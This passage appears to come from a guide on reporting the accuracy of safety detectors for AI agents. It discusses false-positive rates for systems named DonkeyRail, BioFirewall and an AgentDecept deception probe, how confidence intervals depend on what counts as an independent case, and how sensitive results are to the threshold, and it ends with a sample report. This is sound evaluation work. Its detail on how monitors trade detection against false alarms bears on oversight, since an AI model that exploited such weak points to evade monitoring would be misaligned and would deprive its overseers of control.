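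The description of the harmless cases matters as much as their number. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 71% of the replies in which the user had asked the agent to quote or reuse a text, and 2% of the others. The overall rate was 36% because half of the test replies involved such a request. In an inbox where one reply in 20 did, the overall rate would be between 5% and 6%.

A confidence interval depends on what counts as an independent case. The complete BioFirewall system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03% on the refusal rate if the plans are independent. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them differ in a single name. If each template counts as one case, the upper limit is 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. A report also has to specify whether its false-positive rate is per action or per task, because the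 rate per task can be many times higher.

Finally, the report should give results at one or two nearby thresholds to show how much a small error in setting the threshold would matter. For the gate, moving from three false alarms to four on the full test set changed detection by one percentage point. For the AgentDecept probe, moving from a 1% to a 2% false-positive rate tripled detection.

All of this fits in a few lines. A report on detector A might read: "We set the threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 harmless actions from coding sessions in March. On 10,000 actions from similar sessions in April, the detector flagged 60 of 100 harmful actions (95% interval 50% to 69%) and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%), counted per action. At a lower threshold, it flagged 80 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones."
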